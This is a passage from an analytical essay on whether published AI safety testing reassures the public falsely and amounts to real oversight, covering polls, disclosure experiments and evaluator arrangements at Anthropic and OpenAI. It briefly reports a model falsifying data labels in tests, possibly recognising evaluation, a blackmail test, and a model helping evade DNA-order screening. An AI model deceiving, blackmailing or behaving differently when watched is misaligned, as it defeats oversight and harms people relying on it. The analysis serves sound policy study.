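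This is awkward for AI testing, because the most important doubts about a test are hard to put into numbers. Testers can calculate a range for the chance error in a failure rate, but nobody can yet do the same for the possibility that the model recognised the test, or that the testers never thought of the dangerous prompt. Testers have to express those doubts in words, which seem to reduce trust more than numbers do. The reduction was still small in the experiments, but people may react differently to vague language about a pathogen than about an unemployment rate.

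These experiments also can't show what happens when a figure stated with confidence later proves wrong. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns of a possible bad reaction "if people end up feeling misled", as much of the British public did in 1996. An institution should therefore weigh the slight loss of trust from admitting doubt against the chance of a much larger loss later. When a claim is very likely to be true, staying confident might still serve the institution's own interests better, which helps explain why so many institutions do it.

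### The drug facts box

A frank account is of little use if readers trust it but cannot understand it. Schwartz and Woloshin, who studied beliefs about drug approval, also developed a "drug facts box", a one-page table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred in people who took a drug and in people who did not. In 2009, they and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*.

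Participants in both trials saw real drug advertisements. The control groups' advertisements came with the usual "brief summary", a page of small print about risks. The other groups saw a facts box instead.

In one trial, participants read about two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. Of those given the box, 70 per cent recognised this, compared with 8 per cent of the control group, who were given the small print. In the box group, 68 per cent said they would take the better drug if both were free, compared with 31 per cent of the control group. In the other trial, which covered drugs to prevent heart disease, 72 per cent of the box group correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

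These effects are very large and concern what people believed about the drugs, which is closer to the critics' third premise than ratings of trust are. They also show how little disclosure can achieve on its own. Both groups received information about risks, but only one received it in a form that most people could use. Like the small print, a system card of more than a hundred pages is hard for most people to use, even if it is honest.

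A box could also make things worse. The drug figures came from trials that compared patients who took a drug with patients who did not. If a developer put a score from a narrow simulation into an equally neat table, readers might think the evidence was just as solid. In the label experiments, people trusted a system more when its label listed principles, even though the label didn't say how anyone had checked them. An AI version would therefore need to state what the testers left out, in type as large as the result.

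### One test result, written twice

Apollo Research's data-labelling test of GPT-6 Astra is a good one to practise on, because an outside body ran it and the result was mostly good. A press officer could summarise it like this:

> Independent experts ran GPT-6 Astra through 20,000 trials of a research task and did not once catch it falsifying data.

This is true. It is also misleading, because it leaves out another 10,000 runs, in which Astra sometimes cheated. A better sentence would be:

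In three days of testing, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm. Apollo did not test real research work and could not rule out that the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

The second version is nearly three times as long, but it names the tester and gives the scope, the result and the main gaps. It also lets readers infer that instructions matter. A company planning to use Astra to label data would learn from it to explain why accuracy is important, which it could not learn from the first version.

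The writer could add a range in brackets. If we treat the 17 failures as independent rare events, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate is about 0.10 to 0.27 per cent. This range accounts only for chance variation, and only on prompts like Apollo's. The writer would still have to explain in words the more serious doubt about whether the model recognised the test.

The sentence still omits that OpenAI decided whether to release the model. A reader interested in oversight would also want to know this, and a box would have room for it.

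### Whether frankness is worth the alarm

A company might object that the better sentence would bring it bad press. Reporters could easily run the headline "AI caught falsifying research data," while a rival that published only the first version would get no such coverage. If only frank companies get bad press, companies will learn to be vague, and the public will know less.

The objection has some force. Anthropic explained its blackmail test carefully in the system card, and the headlines still frightened people. The experiments on uncertainty do not fully answer the objection. They show that people tolerate imprecise numbers, but not that they tolerate unpleasant ones, and Poortinga and Pidgeon found that undecided people give bad news extra weight.

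The ministry's chief vet made much the same objection about BSE, and publicity would probably have cost farmers some sales in 1987. When the news came out in 1996, the market for British beef shrank by an estimated 36 per cent in real terms within a year, and an export trade worth £700 million a year disappeared. Much of that loss was unavoidable once people had started to die. But if the ministry had admitted a small risk from the beginning, it could have tightened the rules without contradicting itself, and the news might have felt less like a betrayal.

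An individual AI company faces a harder choice than the ministry did, because it has competitors. A company that writes the frank sentence puts itself at an immediate disadvantage, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from a better-informed public. Drug companies would face the same problem if each could decide how much to say about side effects. American law requires their advertisements to disclose the main risks, so no company loses customers to a rival that keeps quiet. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on each company's candour, but it does little to justify letting them all write the first sentence.

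## Whether visible voluntary testing lowers demand for binding rules

The critics' fourth premise is that people who are reassured by safety tests will ask less of outside bodies. Opinion polls show that large majorities still want a law, although AI companies have tested their models in public view for several years, mostly as a voluntary programme (restraint or testing that firms adopt without a law requiring it). These polls don't refute the premise, because they measure only how much oversight people want now. The premise concerns how much more they would want if the companies tested less or talked about it less, and only an experiment can measure that.

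### What people tell pollsters

In June 2026 the survey company Verasight polled 1,690 American adults at its own expense. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent supported making companies disclose the safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system that turned out to pose a risk. Support differed little by party. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans favoured independent review.

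Survey respondents can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, though. In the same poll, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, so some of the 89 per cent may have been expressing a general dislike of AI companies. Questions that make respondents choose between alternatives are more informative.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put such choices to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of its questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, according to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, polled Republican voters, and The Hill reported the results in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The table shows their questions alongside one of Verasight's. The remaining respondents were unsure or, in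 the Republican poll, wanted no testing.

| Poll | Choice offered | Government or mandatory option | Company or voluntary option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| The Hill (Republican voters) | Mandatory or voluntary testing | 71% | 17% |
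| Verasight | Final say when government and companies disagree about safety | 49% | 16% |

Advocacy groups choose their own questions, and the AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that people join by choice. But Verasight's result supports the same conclusion, and so does a University of Maryland survey about AI programs that make decisions, which gave people arguments on both sides before asking for their view. Majorities of 59 to 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that the private sector can deal with risks faster than government. Yet 79 per cent finally wanted such programs to pass a government test before use. This counts against the critics, because most people who were convinced by an argument for leaving the matter to companies still wanted the test.

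The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports on a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent said "too little", compared with 43 per cent of those who expected it to be very positive. This gives some support to the critics, since people who worried less were less likely to want more regulation. But the survey can't show whether safety tests affected how worried people were.

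British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that of 3,513 residents surveyed, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in an earlier survey. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89 per cent supported independent regulation in later polling by the same institute.

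An experiment in seven countries found a weaker preference for government over companies. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

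Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, but they chose government proposals only about 3 points more often than those from firms. These gaps understate people's preferences because about 43 per cent of the time the two proposals in a pair had the same feature being compared, so that feature couldn't affect the choice. Where one proposal came from a government and the other from firms, the gap works out at about 3 / 0.57, or 5 points. The government's proposal won by roughly 53 to 47, a much narrower margin than 65 to 22.

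Part of the difference comes from the question. Participants weren't choosing between mandatory and voluntary rules, because a regulation that firms develop might still be binding. Answers also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred that government develop the regulation, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere feel about companies regulating themselves.

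People who agree that somebody should supervise AI also disagree about who should do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025. Seventy-eight per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many polls, also found low to middling trust in companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments.

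### Asking for a rule that may already exist

Some people who support mandatory testing may believe that it is already mandatory. Polls count them as supporters of oversight along with people who know that no such rule exists, but only the second group has a reason to write to a representative about it. If much of the public thinks testing is already mandatory, a poll can show 89 per cent support even when few people are asking for a rule.

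No poll appears to have asked people whether they think the law already requires AI companies to test their models. The nearest evidence is in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries. Eighty-three per cent of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, yet 43 per cent thought the existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Since only 17 per cent knew of any rules, at least a quarter of respondents must have considered the protection adequate without knowing of any. Some may have had the companies' own safeguards in mind, while others were presumably guessing.

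In the same survey, 73 per cent of respondents in India thought the rules were adequate and 48 per cent thought AI needed regulation, while in Finland the figures were 23 and 86 per cent. Believing that the rules are adequate may therefore lower demand for regulation, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence.

Americans look less complacent. About half of the respondents to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. If people who expect few safeguards are not demanding rules, it is probably not because they think safeguards are already in place. But neither question was about testing, and someone who expects bad policy could still assume that a company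 must at least test a product before selling it.

*Policy misperceptions and support for gun control legislation* (Aronow and Miller, 2016) examined how mistaken beliefs about American background checks relate to support for stricter gun laws. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check a buyer's background but exempts private sales. In the paper's national poll of 1,384 people, 41 per cent wrongly believed that the federal government already required checks on all purchases, according to The Trace (2016), a news outlet that covers guns.

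Among people who strongly favoured universal checks, 89 per cent of those who knew that the law did not require them wanted stricter gun laws, compared with 74 per cent of those who thought it already did. If the mistake caused the whole 15-point difference, and 41 per cent of this group were making it, correcting everyone would raise the group's support for stricter laws by about 6 points (0.41 × 15). The true effect could be smaller, because people who know gun law well probably differ in other ways. Miller said the pair were thinking of an experiment to see whether telling people what the law was would change their views.

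People who wrongly believed a safeguard existed were less likely to want it strengthened, which is very close to the critics' premise. But the effect may be small, since three-quarters of them still wanted stricter laws.

The gun case also shows that support from a large majority may not be enough to pass a law. In 2013, after a mass shooting at a school, 91 per cent of Americans in one poll supported universal background checks, but a bill to extend checks to gun shows and internet sales failed in the Senate by six votes. Aronow and Miller found that 71 per cent of people who wanted looser gun laws would never vote for a candidate who disagreed with them, compared with 34 per cent of people who wanted stricter ones. This gives politicians a stronger electoral reason to listen to the first group.

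Voluntary testing might therefore affect how strongly people care about binding rules more than whether they support them. Someone could keep supporting a law but stop thinking it urgent, and polls would hardly change. But a gap between public opinion and the law can also arise without any misunderstanding. In *Great (public) expectations*, an opinion piece from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2025) complains that the British government has chosen lighter regulation than it promised before its election, although the public wants binding controls. If that is right, the government failed to act on demand that already existed.

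### An experiment on voluntary programmes

The best experimental evidence on whether voluntary action lowers demand for binding rules comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) started from the suspicion that firms can use modest voluntary restraint as a political strategy, to make regulation look unnecessary. Earlier research on business influence had concentrated on lobbying, in which firms tell officials not to regulate.

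The researchers ran experiments on how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies set up voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which makes sense because a programme that only some join leaves the others free to pollute.

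A drop in support for a law can be reasonable. One purpose of a law is to bind companies that would not volunteer, so it would achieve less if all of them had already cut their pollution. But a modest voluntary programme can leave much of the pollution in place, and some people may have noticed only that companies were acting, without asking how much difference it made.

People can't tell from the word "red-teamed" how thoroughly an AI system was tested. If modest testing lowers demand for a law, as modest environmental programmes did, a company that mainly wants to avoid a law has less reason to pay for more thorough testing.

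Both activists and officials responded, though one might have expected neither group to be easily swayed. The officials' response matters more to the critics' argument, because an official who thinks a problem is under control can drop a proposal even while voters still care about it.

As in much survey research, people in these experiments answered soon after learning about a programme, and the effect may fade. In real politics, opponents would also attack the programme as inadequate, and journalists might check whether the companies had kept their word. It is also hard to predict how an average drop in support would affect a vote, because it could mean that most people became slightly less supportive or that a few changed their minds completely.

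### When voluntary action helps the case for a law

Voluntary action can also increase support for regulation. Companies know their own products best, so if they spend money guarding against a danger, observers may conclude that the danger is real. And once companies have taken a precaution without going bankrupt, they can no longer argue convincingly that a law requiring it would ruin them.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found that an early version, with its outer filters off, would usually help someone try to evade the screening of DNA orders, which suggests that the danger is real. OpenAI corrected the model and released it publicly within about three weeks of giving SecureBio access, which suggests that outside testing does not delay a product for years. A legislator who read that history might think a mandatory test would be worthwhile and would not delay releases too long.

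Companies that already test may even welcome a law, because it would impose the cost of testing on less careful competitors who now avoid it. This gives them a reason to publicise their testing other than keeping regulators away.

So the same announcement can reassure people that somebody is dealing with the danger or persuade them that the danger deserves a law. In the environmental experiments, reassurance had the stronger effect, though the announcements may also have persuaded some people that a law was needed.

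The signal is likely to be stronger for AI testing. A company that voluntarily cuts its pollution has reduced the harm, while a company that tests a model has only measured something, and the result can be alarming. Anthropic's blackmail test was voluntary, and the headlines about it gave readers little reason to think the problem was under control. The premise that visible testing lowers demand for binding rules is therefore most plausible for announcements that give the amount of testing, which is reassuring, and omit the results, which might not be.

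### Why a regulator might wait

Voluntary action can change when regulation arrives, even when it does not change anyone's mind about regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists who can organise boycotts, and a regulator. It treats their conflict partly as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first.

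In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the administrative cost of making and enforcing public rules, but it also causes delays. Who benefits depends on whether a regulator might act. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, so activist pressure helps the activists and harms the companies. With one, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and they gain while activists lose.

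A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why a sensible regulator might wait. Suppose that a rule would cost *c* to make and enforce and would end the harm at once. Without any action, the harm costs *h* a month, and each month there is a probability *q* that the industry will fix the problem itself. The regulator can expect to wait 1/*q* months, at a total cost of *h*/*q*. Waiting is cheaper than making the rule if

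*h*/*q* < *c*

Suppose the rule costs 100, the harm costs 5 a month, and each month there is a 10 per cent chance of a voluntary fix. If the regulator waits, the public puts up with the harm for ten months on average, at an average total cost of 50. That is half the cost of the rule, so the regulator is right to wait.

Now suppose the harm is really 20 a month, but reassuring test results have led the regulator to believe it is 5. Waiting will cost 200, twice as much as acting, but the regulator's own calculation still favours waiting. False reassurance can therefore delay a rule without making anybody oppose it. Exaggerated promises can do the same by raising the regulator's estimate of *q*, so a company that wants to delay a rule benefits from always appearing to be about to fix the problem.

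The danger is greater when harm is rare and severe. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of a disaster that causes 20,000 units of harm also averages 20 units a month, but in most months no harm occurs. A regulator who judges by what has happened so far will estimate the harm as close to zero.

Voluntary commitments do better in a different model. Han and Lenaerts (2021) worry that governments will stifle a technology they do not yet understand. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, they modelled developers who race for supremacy in AI and can either act independently or sign a binding agreement to act safely. In every short-term race the model covers, these commitments led to outcomes that were good for society.

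The agreements work in that model because peers or an institution punish developers who break them. That makes them very different from a company's announcement that it has tested its AI system. A developer that signs an agreement with real penalties has accepted much of what accountability requires, even though it signed voluntarily. The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to. Voluntary commitments can be a good substitute for some rules when developers are penalized for breaking them, but without penalties they can be a way to delay binding rules.

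### How far this carries over to AI

AI testing differs from the environmental programmes first in how many companies take part. A few large developers publish long system cards and invite outside evaluators in, while others do less. The environmental programmes reduced support for regulation most when every company joined, so patchy AI testing should reduce it less. People would be right to keep supporting regulation in that case, because a dangerous model from one careless developer can do great harm however carefully its competitors test theirs.

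The effect could grow if the companies acted together. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey of American adults that found about as much support for industry-wide self-regulation as for government regulation. Fifty-four per cent said the government should create rules for AI companies, and 53 per cent said the companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16 per cent wanted each company to make its own rules, which is the usual arrangement for voluntary testing. The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023 looked like a joint effort by the leading companies, and such an announcement is more likely to reduce demand for binding rules than any single system card.

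In the same survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests, while 48 per cent named the government. Independent experts can include evaluators like SecureBio, which has no power to stop a release, so people who mainly want independent testing could be satisfied by an arrangement without any oversight. But Verasight found that 80 per cent want the government to be able to block a risky system, which suggests that many would not be satisfied if someone explained the difference between testing and oversight.

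The second difference is that participants in an experiment can assume companies did what the researchers describe, while in real life people hear it from the company and may not believe it. In the Verasight poll, 43 per cent thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third said they didn't know enough to judge. A respected outside evaluator's name might overcome that distrust where a company's own word would not, as with the trust seals on AI products.

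Two surveys have measured how trust in companies relates to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. This result may not count against the critics, because if a passed test reassures people, it presumably does so by making AI seem less risky, and an analysis that compares people with the same view of the risk will miss that effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the link between trust in the company and support for stronger regulation became insignificant once perceived risk was included, and suggests that trust may matter mainly because it affects how much risk people see. Neither survey shows whether reading about a safety test changes how risky people think AI is.

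Support for a law also depends on the alternative people are offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent did. A milder measure can evidently take away most of the support for a harsher one, as Malhotra and colleagues would predict. But the milder measure here was still a legal requirement, and when the institute offered voluntary review instead, only 22 per cent accepted it. American voters seem much more willing to accept mandatory standards in place of a ban than to rely on a company's promise.

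This evidence makes the fourth premise doubtful as a claim about what the American public says it wants. Years of publicity about voluntary tests preceded the current polls, and may have lowered support for required testing somewhat, but can't have dissuaded most people. The premise is more plausible as a claim about how strongly people feel, which decided the fate of the gun bill, and about officials, whom modest programmes did dissuade. Officials have also usually heard more about the industry's efforts than voters have.

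Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues with AI testing. The closest thing is a short experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which is mainly a survey about whether AI could have feelings. Participants imagined that they worked at a technology company and believed its largest model had developed subjective experience. Some then learned that there were safeguards to reduce the chance that the model would suffer, some learned that there were none, and a control group learned nothing about safeguards.

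Among the public, 34 per cent of the control group chose one of the two answers most opposed to the project, compared with 60 per cent of those who learned there were no safeguards. People who hear nothing about safeguards may therefore give a company some credit for unmentioned precautions, as buyers seem to do with unlabelled products. But the safeguards protected the AI rather than its users, and participants judged the project, not a law.

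In a proper replication, researchers would tell different participants that none, half or all of the leading developers test their models, vary how thorough the tests are, and include officials as well as voters. They should also ask participants how dangerous they think AI is and how much they think a testing law would cost the companies. If news of voluntary testing made a law seem cheaper and the danger greater, but support for the law still dropped, the researchers would know that people had understood what the testing implied and felt satisfied anyway. The study also needs a condition with no equivalent in the environmental experiments, in which participants learn that the companies tested their models and some of the models failed.

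## Whether current outside testing of AI amounts to oversight

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators workspace in its offices, and OpenAI agreed to do much the same. A legislator who hears this could reasonably think that somebody now supervises the two companies. The critics' fifth premise is that people with the power to establish oversight accept weak testing in its place. The premise makes sense only if the evaluators lack something an overseer would have. Several evaluators have published the terms they work under, so readers can check whether they do.

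### Four questions about an outside body

The questions follow from Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor answers to a forum.

1. Can the outside body compel access to models, records and staff? If not, it sees what the developer chooses to show.
2. Who pays and chooses it? A body that needs the developer's goodwill may judge leniently.
3. Can it publish without the developer's consent? If not, nobody else can act on what it finds.
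4. Does a bad result have consequences?

Outside testing amounts to oversight only if the answers to the first, third and fourth questions are yes. The question about money is less clear-cut, because payment is a problem when the developer can use it as leverage. American national banks pay the fees that fund their federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they can't choose their examiners or stop paying after a bad report.

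A strong answer to one question can also make up for a weak answer to another. Bank examiners would seem to fail the question about publication, because they keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but their agency can order a bank to change. An evaluator without that power needs the right to publish much more than bank examiners do, because bad publicity is the only consequence it can cause.

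### What an audit can leave unexamined

A body could do well on all four questions and still examine the wrong thing. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities when Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that these audits often checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. An auditor can confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure and files the forms without learning whether patients get good care.

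Auditors check procedures rather than quality because procedures leave records and quality is hard to measure. Organisations then learn to produce the records that auditors want. Knowing that somebody has checked reassures outsiders, though they may have little idea what the check covered. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" and observed that when one fails, people tend to ask for more auditing.

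Goodman and Trehu (2022) raised a similar worry about audits of algorithms in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. The term "audit washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In audit washing, a company takes credit for an audit that was inadequate or had no clear standard, and the audit gives false assurance about practices that may be harmful or illegal.

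An AI evaluation would be hollow if the evaluator confirmed that a developer followed its own safety policy and ran the tests it had listed, without asking whether the tests were any good. But reviewing procedures is sometimes useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model. Testing the finished model won't reveal, for example, that a company's monitors miss some of its internal uses of the model. Severe problems may also arise while staff use a model internally, long before release. Power's argument is therefore a reason to ask what an evaluator examined, rather than to dismiss anyone who looks at paperwork.

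### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the four questions to the main arrangements in force or newly signed at the end of 2026.

| Outside body | Can it compel access? | Who pays and chooses it? | Can it publish without consent? | Does a bad result have consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment but uses free computing | Its conclusions, yes; Anthropic can redact evidence | None that METR can impose |
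| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | No | OpenAI chose them; at least one takes no payment | In part; OpenAI can ask for redactions and time to fix faults | None that they can impose |
| UK and US government institutes | No | Governments | Depends on agreements with developers | None by law, though governments can apply pressure |
| Auditors under California's new laws | No | The business that wants the audit | SB 813 gives no such right | No liability solely for missing a standard |
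| European Commission | Yes | The European Union | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

Only the Commission has oversight in the full sense. The other four differ widely, mostly in how much of the truth can become public.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and share their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. It also reports that Anthropic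 cannot veto their findings, but can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

A test of such terms came three weeks later, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

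METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. This right was broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

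Readers therefore got a verdict and a notice that most of the best evidence was missing. They have to trust METR, but they know this, which they would not learn from a line about "extensive testing".

The access also exposed a misleading phrase that nobody could have caught from outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

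METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The kind of audit Power criticizes, which only produces comfort, would probably not have reached that conclusion.

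Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to supply the redacted material or the unredacted report, and said the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

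A parliament is a standard example of an accountability forum, but this one received a courteous explanation without the evidence needed to judge it. There is a serious reason for withholding that evidence, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make AI less safe. But a committee can read documents in private, and the letter did not offer that option.

Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank has to admit its examiner and act on the regulator's orders, whereas METR has no comparable authority over Anthropic. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. That claim is hard to dispute, but Gyges's further suggestion that the plan looks like an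 attempt to evade oversight fits less well with what METR later published.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's terms for outside testers have loosened a great deal within a year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with these testers, which required them to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential, so a tester needed permission to tell the public what it had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

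The four organisations that OpenAI announced as embedded assessors in November 2026 have more freedom. For its six-week pilot, Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no money from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing. OpenAI keeps four kinds of control:

- It reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part.
- It decides whether they get any access beyond what the two sides agreed at the start.
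- It sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- It bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the staff will work with at least one of them.

Transluce can say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so a bad result will reach people who can act on it. But the committee's members belong to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and outsiders cannot make them act.

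Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

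The rules on conversations with staff may matter most. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee worried about a model would presumably also prefer to raise the concern before the company hears of the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

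Developers can also control when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give software makers this time because publishing a flaw at once would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a model deceives its users, since those users could protect themselves if they knew.

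The four assessors also do different jobs. METR will choose what to investigate within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A headline about "four independent assessors" would obscure this difference.

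Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its own work. This right is the biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts. It can reduce false reassurance, because an evaluator that can describe what it was unable to check can correct readers who assume it checked everything. Transluce has already begun to do this, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of accountability and oversight.

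### Government institutes without legal powers

The British and American government institutes rely on developers' consent to test models, as nonprofits do, although testing by a government sounds more like oversight. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and has no statutory right to demand access to a model. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

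Both institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on the companies' fees, but they still need the companies' cooperation. In 2024 the British institute said it aimed to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary and security-sensitive information. The full agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell what a developer may remove from a report or how long it may delay one. The nonprofits are now more open about these terms than the governments are.

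Governments can still influence AI companies informally. OpenAI held back general access to GPT-5.6 because the US government wanted time to assess it. A company with many reasons to stay on good terms with Washington may treat a request almost as an order. But informal power depends on whether the officials in office want to use it, and the White House has preferred that the industry police itself. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes an official who thought companies understood the administration's voluntary framework well enough. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies worried about their models were free to throttle them.

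That remark is useful evidence on the fifth premise. The official was content with a voluntary arrangement, as the critics would predict, but cited the companies' expertise and freedom to act as the reason and did not mention reassuring test results.

### California regulates the auditors

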